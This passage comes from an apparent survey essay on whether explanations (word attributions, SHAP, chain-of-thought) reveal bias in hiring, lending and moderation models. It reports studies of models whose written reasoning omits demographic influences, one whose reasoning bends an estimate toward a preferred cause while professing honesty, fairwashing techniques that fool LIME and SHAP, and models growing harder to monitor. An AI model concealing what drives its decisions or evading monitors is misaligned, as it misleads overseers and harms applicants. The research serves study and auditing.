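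Brandl and colleagues call fairness and explainability "orthogonal", a strong claim to base on two English datasets and one family of fairly small models. In their main comparison, nobody read an explanation and fixed the problems it revealed. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the hope that the two properties occur together than against the idea that a developer could use explanations to make a model fairer.

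Later work has mostly supported the finding of independence. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) returned to the human-rights cases with a training penalty intended to weaken stereotypes. The gap in predicted violations between cases that mentioned ethnic minorities and other cases barely changed, from 11.9 to 11.7 points, but the explanations became less faithful in all five training runs. Keeping only the top 5% of words shifted the model's prediction by 17.0 points on average, up from 12.8. An auditor who watched only the explanations would have seen a clear change and might have mistaken it for a change in fairness. The evidence is more favourable for single decisions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that highlighted words can flag biased predictions, though they do not reliably identify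 the fairer of several models.

Researchers have also begun to ask whether explanations are themselves fair. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had language models turn attribution scores into prose for lay readers, with the person's protected attribute disclosed, withheld or swapped. They found significant disparities between groups with every model and dataset, and recommend auditing the written explanations separately from the model that makes the decision. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that equal attributions would not guarantee fairness either, because some groups may be less able to understand an explanation or act on it.

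### Why a repair needs a cause

The best argument for explanation comes, oddly enough, from Hardt and colleagues, whose own method does without it. They describe two lenders whose scores produce exactly the same statistics. One lender adds up an applicant's financial activity, X, and a proxy for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. Writing the group as A, which is +1 or −1, the score is

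R = X + A

The other lender scores people by income alone, which directly affects whether they can repay but is higher on average in the group with A = +1. Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that score, group and repayment are related in the same way in both cases. Any test that uses only these three quantities therefore gives the same result for both lenders.

In both cases, the score that equalises error rates is R − A. For the lender using the proxy, subtracting A means ignoring the language spoken at home, which most people would call removing a bias. For the lender using income, it means taking points from one group and giving them to the other, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination". That may be justified, but it needs a reason other than removing a bias.

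An employer with an impact ratio of 0.70 is in much the same position. If the model gives credit for a language the job does not require, the developer should fix the model. If the gap comes from a required licence that fewer people in group B hold, the better remedy may be training or wider recruitment. With a faithful explanation, the employer could tell which cause applies. The explanation might also reveal a bias nobody thought to test for, as Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped, whereas a paired-input audit covers only the markers the auditor chose to change.

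But naming the feature is only part of finding the cause. Hardt and colleagues show that even complete data on language, financial activity and income would not distinguish their two lenders, unless someone also knew what the features meant and which of them affected repayment. Audits can supply some of the same information as explanations. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes an audit that reports which features the gap between groups varies with. If such an audit found that the gap was widest among applicants with short work histories, the employer would still have to find out whether the model was penalising career breaks or was just less accurate when it had little information about an applicant.

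## Can explanations that highlight words reveal a biased decision?

The most familiar way to explain a text classifier's decision is to highlight words in the text. If a filter's toxicity score seems to depend on the word "Muslim", a moderator has a reason to doubt the decision. Highlights can be quite good at exposing such cases in small models, provided someone has listed the words to watch. They are a poor way to choose between models, and a missing highlight is very weak evidence that a word did not affect the decision.

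### How a word gets its score

The simplest attribution method is occlusion, which deletes a word, runs the model again and subtracts the new score from the original. Suppose a filter gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.82, and 0.55 without the identity word. The word's attribution is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. If replacing the word with another group's identity word gives a score of 0.58, and there are only two groups, individual unfairness is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24.

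These numbers are close, but they measure different things. Occlusion compares the comment with one that mentions no group, and individual unfairness compares it with one that mentions a different group. If the other group's word had scored 0.80, the attribution would still be 0.27, but individual unfairness would be only 0.02. The filter would then be overreacting about equally to any mention of a group.

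Gradient methods use the model's internals. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and a gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each number. A word has hundreds of these rates, so the method must combine them into one figure. Averaging them lets positive and negative rates cancel. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, avoids this but loses the direction in which the word pushed the score. The input × gradient variant multiplies the gradient by the word's own numbers, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

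LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, approximate the model with a simpler one. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as choosing the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, π(x′) gives more weight to copies x′ that are closer to the original input, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The weights in g are the attributions.

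SHAP takes its weights from game theory. It averages the difference a word makes to the score over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose the score depends on only two words, the identity word and an insult. The score is 0.82 with both, 0.55 with only the insult, 0.30 with only the identity word and 0.10 with neither. The identity word adds 0.27 when the insult is present and 0.20 when it is absent, so its SHAP value is 0.235. The insult's value is 0.485, and the two add up to 0.72, the difference between 0.82 and 0.10. A comment of 20 words has over a million subsets, so a common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values from a sample of them by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does.

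The identity word therefore gets 0.27 from occlusion and 0.235 from SHAP, and neither result is wrong. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only the model's scores, but gradients require access to the model itself, which an employer who rents a commercial system usually lacks.

### Finding biased predictions

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether such scores help with fairness in hate speech detection. They used comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They selected comments that mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews, and left out those with slurs. They explained the predictions of five models: BERT, the related RoBERTa, and three chat models with three to eight billion parameters. Their 16 explanation variants included occlusion, several gradient-based methods, KernelSHAP and attention, the weights a model uses when it combines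 information from different words.

For each comment, they took the identity-word attribution with the largest absolute value and checked whether it rose with individual unfairness. The table gives some of their results for race on Civil Comments. The faithfulness figures come from the usual test of masking the top-ranked words, and higher is better.

| Method | BERT: faithfulness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: faithfulness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
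|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |
| DecompX (traces each word through the layers) | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |

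Wang and colleagues conclude that the better explanation methods detect biased predictions effectively. That seems fair for BERT, where a correlation of 0.66 means attribution accounts for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness. For Qwen3-4B, a newer chat model, the best correlation is 0.32, which accounts for about 10%. KernelSHAP was close to useless on that model, although SHAP is one of the best-known explanation methods.

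The most faithful explanations were not the best at finding bias. On BERT, DecompX did best on the masking test of faithfulness but was only middling at finding bias, while occlusion with the sign ignored was best at finding bias but middling on the masking test. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Faithfulness tests evaluate the scores of all the words, whereas bias detection here depends only on the scores of the identity words. The tests also mask words, whereas the measure of individual unfairness replaces one group with another. They advise against choosing a method for fairness work on its faithfulness score alone.

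Highlights identified biased predictions better than asking a model whether it had been biased. Qwen3-4B reported bias in only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those had lower individual unfairness than the rest. When the researchers flagged the half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores, individual unfairness averaged 5.02 points among the flagged predictions and 0.09 among the others. The link was weaker among predictions with the same label and group, where the flag's correlation with unfairness was 0.194. The highest correlation from asking either of two models was 0.104, which came from having the model list the words that had influenced it.

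However, anyone with a list of identity words can measure individual unfairness directly by swapping them. Estimating it from an attribution may still be useful when a text stops making sense if the group changes. People can also inspect a highlight, and in a trial with six annotators, some kinds of highlight helped people spot biased predictions. But the main attraction of explanations was that they might reveal a bias nobody had thought to look for. Wang and colleagues scored only the words on their lists, so their correlations don't show whether highlights can do that.

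### Choosing and training a fairer model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether attributions can identify the fairest of several models. They ranked ordinary and debiased versions of each model by their average attribution on identity words, using up to 500 comments, and compared these rankings with the models' individual unfairness on separate test comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the original comments, which ranked the chat models perfectly. Neither the attributions nor the direct measurement predicted gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups better than chance.

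This is probably because debiasing changes the attributions as well as the behaviour. Two scores from the same model are usually on the same scale, but a score of 0.27 in one model and 0.15 in another may not be. Measuring the unfairness directly is also often faster. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, though simple gradients took a quarter of a second.

Attributions were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

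L = L_task + α L_debias

L_task measures ordinary prediction errors, L_debias is the average attribution on identity words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty used integrated gradients and race was the protected attribute, BERT's gap in false negative rates fell from 8.85 to 2.14 points, while its accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. Most other explanation methods also narrowed this gap. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.04 to 3.34 points, even in the version tuned to keep that gap small. This increase is important for a moderation filter because a false positive is a harmless comment marked as toxic.

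The penalty also reduced individual unfairness less than retraining on copies with the groups swapped did. BERT's average individual unfairness for race was 1.47 points with a penalty on input × gradient and about 0.5 with swapped copies. Using both brought it down to 0.001, but the researchers don't report how the combination affected the gaps in error rates.

Training a model to have low attributions on identity words might hide its bias from the explanation without removing it. Dimanov and colleagues had found this in earlier work, so Wang and colleagues repeated their detection test on the retrained BERT models. Occlusion and most of the L2 gradient methods still identified biased predictions. Attention became much worse at identifying them, especially when the training penalty was also based on attention. A developer who uses one kind of explanation to reduce bias during training should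 therefore check the result with another kind.

None of these results covers models that reason in writing before they answer. Wang and colleagues excluded them because their predictions depended mainly on the intermediate reasoning, and not directly on the input. If a hiring model first writes "the candidate lacks leadership experience" and then rejects her, attribution may highlight that sentence and leave open what in the résumé led to it. This is a serious gap, since many current systems work this way. (Whether the written reasoning discloses the bias is a separate question.)

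### Why a low score does not clear a model

A model may penalise women through proxies even if an auditor highlights the important words in a thousand rejected résumés and finds no names, pronouns or religious terms among them. Proxies can also hide each other's effects. Suppose a model deducts 10 points if a résumé mentions a women's college, a women's sports team or both. For an applicant with both, deleting either one changes nothing because the other still triggers the penalty, so occlusion gives each an attribution of zero. SHAP does better, giving each −5, but a penalty spread over ten such clues could leave each with a score too small to notice.

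*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the same problem for SHAP in general. When features are correlated, SHAP credits proxies with effects that a causal analysis would trace to the protected attribute. The survey's hiring example is Amazon's abandoned résumé screener, which had learned from ten years of mostly male hiring. It argues that explanations of the screener's rejections would have credited apparently neutral features and hidden the influence of sex. That is plausible for much of the bias, but the screener also marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and highlighting words might well have revealed that.

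Explanation tools usually leave it to the user to recognise a proxy for a sensitive attribute. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) compared LIME and three other tools using the COMPAS data in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* All four could identify influential variables, but none had a function for examining the effect of sensitive attributes. The comparison recorded only which functions existed, not how well they worked, and tools may have improved since.

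Word lists are a related problem, because nobody can list every word that reveals a person's group. Wang and colleagues measured unfairness with a list of 222 words for each sex. When they computed attributions on just five pronouns, such as "he" and "her", detection was almost as good as with the full list. But pronouns are common and openly gendered. A list for African American English would be much harder to write, because the cue may be a verb form or a missing word.

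### Explanations made to mislead

So far we have assumed that the model's developer is honest. Researchers call using explanations to make an unfair system look fair "fairwashing", and two well-known experiments showed that it is technically possible. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race or sex alone, then disguised them. They exploited the fact that LIME and SHAP query a model with artificially altered inputs, which often look unlike real cases. The disguised classifiers discriminated on real cases but not on the altered ones. For the people in the test data, neither method flagged race or sex as important. The experiments used tables of data on defendants, communities and borrowers rather than text.

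In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which sex was a strong clue. When they manipulated their simplest model's attention, the share on gendered words fell from 51.4% to 1.3%, but accuracy barely changed, from 96.3% to 96.2%. Accuracy without the gendered words would have been 93.8%, so the model was still using them. People who saw the manipulated highlights believed the model was not using gendered words.

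Both experiments are old, and developers now have better methods than raw attention. Researchers are also still working on defences. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to protect LIME and SHAP from the kind of attack that Slack and colleagues devised, and assumes the same scenario, in which a developer has something to hide and regulators can only query the model.

A company could also deceive people without building a special model. The 16 variants in the hate speech study often disagreed, so the company could try several and publish the one that gives identity words the lowest scores. Every figure it published would be a genuine output of a recognised method. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the method before seeing any results.

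*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that no method limited to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its explanations are fair, meaning that people with the same relevant qualifications get the same distribution of explanations whatever their group. Someone could alter an unfair model to imitate a fair one on exactly the inputs that the explanation method will query. The method would then produce the same explanations for both models, though the altered one still treats real people unfairly. An auditor using such a method may find a problem, but finding none does not show that the model is fair.

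The argument holds for a developer who can anticipate the auditor's queries, but it is weaker evidence about how often honest developers' explanations mislead. It also applies to paired-input audits, which a model could pass in the same way if it could recognise artificial résumés. Language models already identify obvious audits when asked. An audit that counts the outcomes of real applicants is much harder to evade, because the model would have to treat those applicants fairly to pass. Inspecting a model's internals and training data gives stronger evidence than examining its outputs alone, though according to the survey, even this cannot settle the question without assumptions about cause and effect.

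### Explanations that work better for some groups

An explanation produced in good faith can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this for LIME, SHAP and other methods that approximate a complex model with a simple one. The data covered income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity, or how closely the simple model matches the complex one, differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, one likely cause is that the data contain fewer examples from minority groups, which makes the approximations around them less reliable.

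These gaps can distort a judgement about the model itself. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the imitation's gap in selection rates differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the imitation's average errors for the two groups. The hiring model described earlier selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Suppose an imitation also selects 50% of group A but selects 45% of group B, which is 10 percentage points too many. Its impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The model's true ratio is 0.70, so an auditor who looked only at the imitation would clear a model that fails the rule.

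Balancing the groups when fitting the imitation reduced these differences but did not remove them. Balagopalan and colleagues studied tables rather than text, so their percentages may not carry over to résumés. But the theorem applies to any such imitation, so as a simple precaution, auditors can report fidelity separately for each group.

### Auditing one hiring decision at a time

A large attribution may also not change the decision. A filter that removes comments scoring above 0.50 would remove the comment in the first example with either group's word, since 0.82 and 0.58 both exceed the cut-off. For a comment scoring 0.52, an attribution of 0.03 would be enough to change the result.

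Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, builds an audit around this point. For each applicant x, it sets the protected features to the values of the advantaged group, runs the model again, and computes

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x with those features replaced)

where s is the model's score. A negative Δ means that the protected features lowered the score. The audit flags a decision if the replacement moves the applicant across the cut-off. Barach compared this with a simpler measure, the share of an applicant's total attribution that falls on protected features. The simpler measure was worse than chance at identifying the decisions that would change, because it ignored how close each applicant was to the cut-off.

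Barach tested the audit on two models trained for the purpose, one on census data about income and one on the COMPAS data. In the census test, which stood in for hiring, protected features changed 8.0% of the decisions. They led to a rejection in 0.9% and helped the person in the rest. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people wrongly rejected in this sense, compared with 6% if reviewers picked cases by group membership. The audit already flags all of these people, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection the replacement reverses, so the 55% is less impressive than it sounds. But the result does show that a group label is a poor guide to which individual decisions a model's bias has changed.

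In the audit's worked case, a woman over 40 from a racial minority scored 28.1 and was rejected, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the protected features replaced. The audit attributes −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race. These add up to about −21.5, just over half of the actual shift of −38.1. The total shift comes from running the model itself, while the individual figures come from a linear approximation of it. The approximation could mislead her about how much each characteristic mattered, but the finding that together they changed the decision doesn't depend on it.

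Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449. The ratio remained far below 0.80 because education and working hours also differed between men and women. Barach therefore recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer instead of correcting them automatically. The census data also made the audit easier to set up, because sex, race and age each had their own column. With a résumé, an auditor would first have to decide which phrases reveal a protected attribute and what to replace them with.

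## Does a model's stated reasoning disclose its bias?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought looks like the ideal explanation. A recruiter can read it without special tools. The reasoning can weigh several factors in ordinary sentences, while a highlight only marks words. Because it comes before the decision, it also seems to show how the model reached it. Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using them regarded them as a way to interpret models. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

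A model's written reasoning can help an auditor find bias, but it can't show that the model is unbiased. An auditor has a good lead if the reasoning cites an applicant's religion, but religion may have changed the decision even if the reasoning never mentions it.

### Why the reasoning can omit the cause

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can store an intermediate result in the text and use it later. But the model also does a lot of computation for each word that doesn't appear in the text. An applicant's name could make "inexperienced" slightly more likely than "promising" whenever the model describes her, and that description could then lead to a rejection without the reasoning mentioning her name. The model produces both the reasoning and the decision, so the same bias can affect both.

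In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a model's stated reasoning can fail to disclose social bias. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) describes how, in that study, cues such as demographic details and the order of the answers steered models without appearing in their reasoning. Karvonen and Marks later found that written reasoning also failed to disclose bias in hiring.

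### A search for unmentioned biases

These studies tested factors that the researchers had chosen. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

1. When two versions of an application differ only in this factor, the decision flips in one direction significantly more often than in the other.
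2. The reasoning cites the factor as a justification in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

Under this definition, dismissing a fact from the application counts as citing it, but simply repeating it does not. A model that writes that religion is "not a factor" has therefore disclosed religion.

The search starts from the applications rather than from a list of protected attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues sorted the applications for each task into ten clusters of similar texts and gave three from each cluster to o3, an OpenAI model. Without access to any decisions, o3 proposed factors that might sway a biased person. For each factor, it also proposed one edit to strengthen it and another to weaken it. A second model wrote the two versions of each application, and a third removed factors whose edits changed too much else. For hiring, 90 of the 260 proposed factors remained after these checks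 and the removal of duplicates.

The researchers then tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, using 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Each test began with 200 applications and grew in stages. They dropped a factor if the model's reasoning cited it too often or its effect looked too weak to reach significance. Of the 90 hiring factors, GPT-4.1's reasoning cited 59 too often and another 25 had no significant effect, which left six.

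### Telling a bias from chance

A single flipped decision proves little, because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. But random flips should occur about equally often in both directions. Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the flips they observed did.

Suppose an auditor makes two versions of 1,000 loan applications, one mentioning a minority religion and one a majority religion. The model approves only the minority version in 60 pairs and only the majority version in 30. It makes the same decision on both versions in the other 910, which the test ignores because they favour neither side. The shift in the approval rate is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. If religion made no difference, the 90 flips should split roughly 45 to 45. The statistic measures how far they depart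 from that:

χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10

A value this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.0016. An auditor who tests many factors needs a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05, since about one in twenty factors with no effect would appear significant at that level. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of factors. With 20 factors, the threshold is 0.0025, and the result is still significant. With 90 factors, the number in the hiring runs, the threshold would be about 0.0006, and the same 3-point shift would not be significant. An audit that tests many factors therefore misses small biases that a narrower audit would detect.

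The example also shows a weakness in the 30% limit. If chance produced 30 flips in each direction, religion caused only the remaining 30, a third of the total. A model that mentioned religion in exactly the pairs where it mattered would cite it in only 33% of the flipped pairs and narrowly avoid the label. A citation rate is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the share of flips that the factor caused.

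### What the search found

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often than majority-religion ones. When the decision flipped between the two versions of an application, the model's reasoning cited religion 12.4% of the time. In one pair that differed by a single sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The published p-value implies that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, and the 3.7-point shift means that religion caused at least a quarter of those flips. The reasoning therefore cited religion in at most about half as many flips as religion caused.

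The same model assessed a janitor who reported an annual income of $156,564. It approved the loan when the application described him as African American, citing "a strong income level", but rejected it when he was described as Caucasian, citing suspected fraud. A loan officer who saw either response alone would probably find it sensible. Across 1,490 pairs, the minority version had a 6.0-point advantage, and the reasoning mentioned ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

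The table gives the number of models with each unverbalized bias and the range of shifts in percentage points. A dash means none were reported.

| Version favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
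| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Fluent English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

The results for race and sex are in the same direction as those of most recent audits of names on résumés. The last three rows are new findings, which an audit of only race and sex would have missed. In one case, an applicant earning $197,930 asked Gemma 3 27B for $73,937 to pay for a holiday. The model rejected the casually worded request on the grounds that the holiday was a "significant red flag", but approved the formal version on the grounds that the overall risk was "very low". Its reasoning cited tone in 2.4% of the cases where a change in tone reversed the decision.

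QwQ-32B showed the preference for Spanish speakers, although the job did not require Spanish. In a follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while adding French or German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points. This suggests that the models respond to the ethnicity Spanish implies and not just to a second language. But each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

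A dash in the table can also stand for a large effect whose cause appears openly in the model's reasoning. When the researchers tested English proficiency, a factor from the loan task, in hiring, it raised one model's interview rate by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning in 79% of responses.

### How far to trust the search

Much of the search depends on automated judges. GPT-5-mini, which judged whether the reasoning cited a factor, agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. Most of its errors were counting a factor as cited when the annotators disagreed, so the search probably missed some unstated biases and wrongly reported few. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave a model 40 biases to apply secretly and 40 to state openly. The search found 34 of the secret ones and correctly excluded all the open ones.

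The rule that a dismissal counts as disclosure is harder to defend. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalized biases and none in admissions, mainly because it mentions demographics so often. For one race-related factor, it did so in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it called demographics "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." If demographics did affect the decision, that statement would mislead a trusting reader more than not mentioning them would.

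Some of the edits were unrealistic. One applicant was a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, and few people would tell a lender that they are Caucasian. The search also tests only what o3 proposes, and its results vary between runs. In five runs on one model's loan decisions, it found a bias by sex every time but a bias by ethnicity only twice, so a run that finds no bias does not show that a model is unbiased.

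The average bias was 3.4 percentage points, which would change the outcome for about 34 applicants in 1,000. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in a neutral sense and leave others to judge which shifts are unfair. A lender might argue that careful writing is a sign of a careful borrower, but would need evidence that tone predicts repayment. Even if it does, a lender that rejects an applicant because of her tone but tells her the problem was her holiday has given her the wrong reason.

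### When the model needs its reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning reply that such failures come from easy tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that on hard enough tasks, a model has to use the text as working memory, so some of its real reasoning must appear there. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) went further, arguing that in earlier failures the model could have settled on its answer internally and then written a rationalisation, but that the text becomes a reliable guide once the model cannot answer without it.

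*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a more modest case. METR treats the text as a scratchpad, and its experiments suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness. The distinction is fair, since a text can leave things out without being false, but a text that omits the influence of the applicant's religion still fails to disclose the bias.

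The same problem limits the evidence in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that on hard benchmarks, people could generally follow leading models' reasoning, and that it contained what someone would need to reach the same answer. But someone could reject a loan on the debt ratio alone, so reasoning that omits religion could pass this test even if religion influenced the model's decision.

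Screening a résumé is also a poor candidate for a task that requires written reasoning, since models can give a yes or no without it. And Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that needing the reasoning is not enough. They had models choose among ten thyroid diagnoses, and kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient and computed

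R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If a model is right in 50% of runs when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex contributed to at least 20% of its correct answers, and the reasoning should cite sex at least that often. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, sex contributed to at least 19% on average, but the reasoning almost never cited it.

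When the researchers added the patient's sex only after the model had settled on an answer, it had about 7% of the full effect, which suggests that sex normally influenced the answer by changing the reasoning. The study covers models of up to 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and a patient's sex may be valid medical evidence. The findings still undermine the idea that reasoning a model needs to reach its answer must reveal what influenced it.

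Bürger and colleagues reconcile the two sides by distinguishing the reasoning a task requires from the reasoning needed to use a particular factor. A model may need many written steps to reach a diagnosis but none to take the patient's sex into account. They expect models to disclose a factor reliably only when using it requires several steps of reasoning, as it very likely did in the experiments by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found partial support for this. They gave models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and mentioned an irrelevant detail about one option. When the model could grasp the detail at once, a monitoring model that read its reasoning detected the detail's influence in 12% of changed choices. Detection rose to 51% when the model had to connect facts scattered through the prompt. Recognizing a name on a résumé requires no such work,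 so models are likely to keep leaving name-based bias out of their stated reasoning.

### Instructions that clean up the text

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested hiring directly. Seven reasoning models rated CVs from 1 to 10, with and without irrelevant details about the candidates. The researchers gave the monitor, based on GPT-5, the exact detail to look for. For details that significantly shifted ratings, the monitor detected the influence in 46% of cases. When the researchers told the reasoning models to judge substance and ignore extraneous context, the detection rate fell to 9%.

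Those two figures cover partly different details, because the instruction changed which details had a significant effect. The result is clearer in the test on everyday choices, where a similar instruction cut detection from 16% to 5% but the models changed their choices almost as often as before. An employer who tells a model to ignore irrelevant details may therefore make bias harder to detect in its reasoning without making its decisions fairer.

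It is also uncertain whether reasoning makes decisions less biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it reduced implicit bias in some model families. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) calls the benefit superficial and found no improvement in how two Qwen models represent gender internally. In the Singapore résumé study, asking for a short rationale slightly widened the average gap between groups.

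### Explanations that predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether an employee would soon quit, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

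NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, would remove a third. Explanations from the model itself helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, so its explanations probably reflect some self-knowledge.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In a test on predicting income, changing the person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more likely, which counts against the idea that models specifically conceal social bias. But there were exceptions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved into the men when the sexes were swapped.

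These results are compatible with the unverbalized biases in hiring and lending. A bias that changes 3% of decisions has little effect on how well anyone can predict the other 97%, so an explanation can omit it and still score well. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where the stakes are high.

### Newer models

Leading models still write misleading reasoning, though model families differ. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the model starts at 54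 million and lowers the estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly promising to be honest. A Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for the good cause. The task is artificial and has nothing to do with social bias, but it shows that a reader may learn more from how the numbers change than from the model's statements about its own honesty.

Recruiters and applicants may not see the reasoning at all, since a product can show only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight models given misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the visible answer did not.

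A model's stated reasoning will probably become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. If models need to write less to solve hard problems, the argument from necessity will apply to fewer tasks, and it never applied strongly to screening résumés.

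## Can bias be located and removed inside a model?

Even if a model's written reasoning leaves out the cause of a decision, that cause must still be somewhere in its computation. Some researchers try to find and edit the model's representation of an applicant's race or sex. In the main test on hiring, this reduced bias more reliably than telling the model to be fair. But it requires access to the model's internals, and someone must decide in advance which attributes should not affect the decision.

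### Attributes as directions

A language model processes a text in layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every word, often several thousand, called activations. These work like coordinates, giving the word a position in a space with one dimension for each number. Suppose that résumés with white names have, on average, slightly different positions from the same résumés with Black names. The direction from one average to the other then carries information about race.

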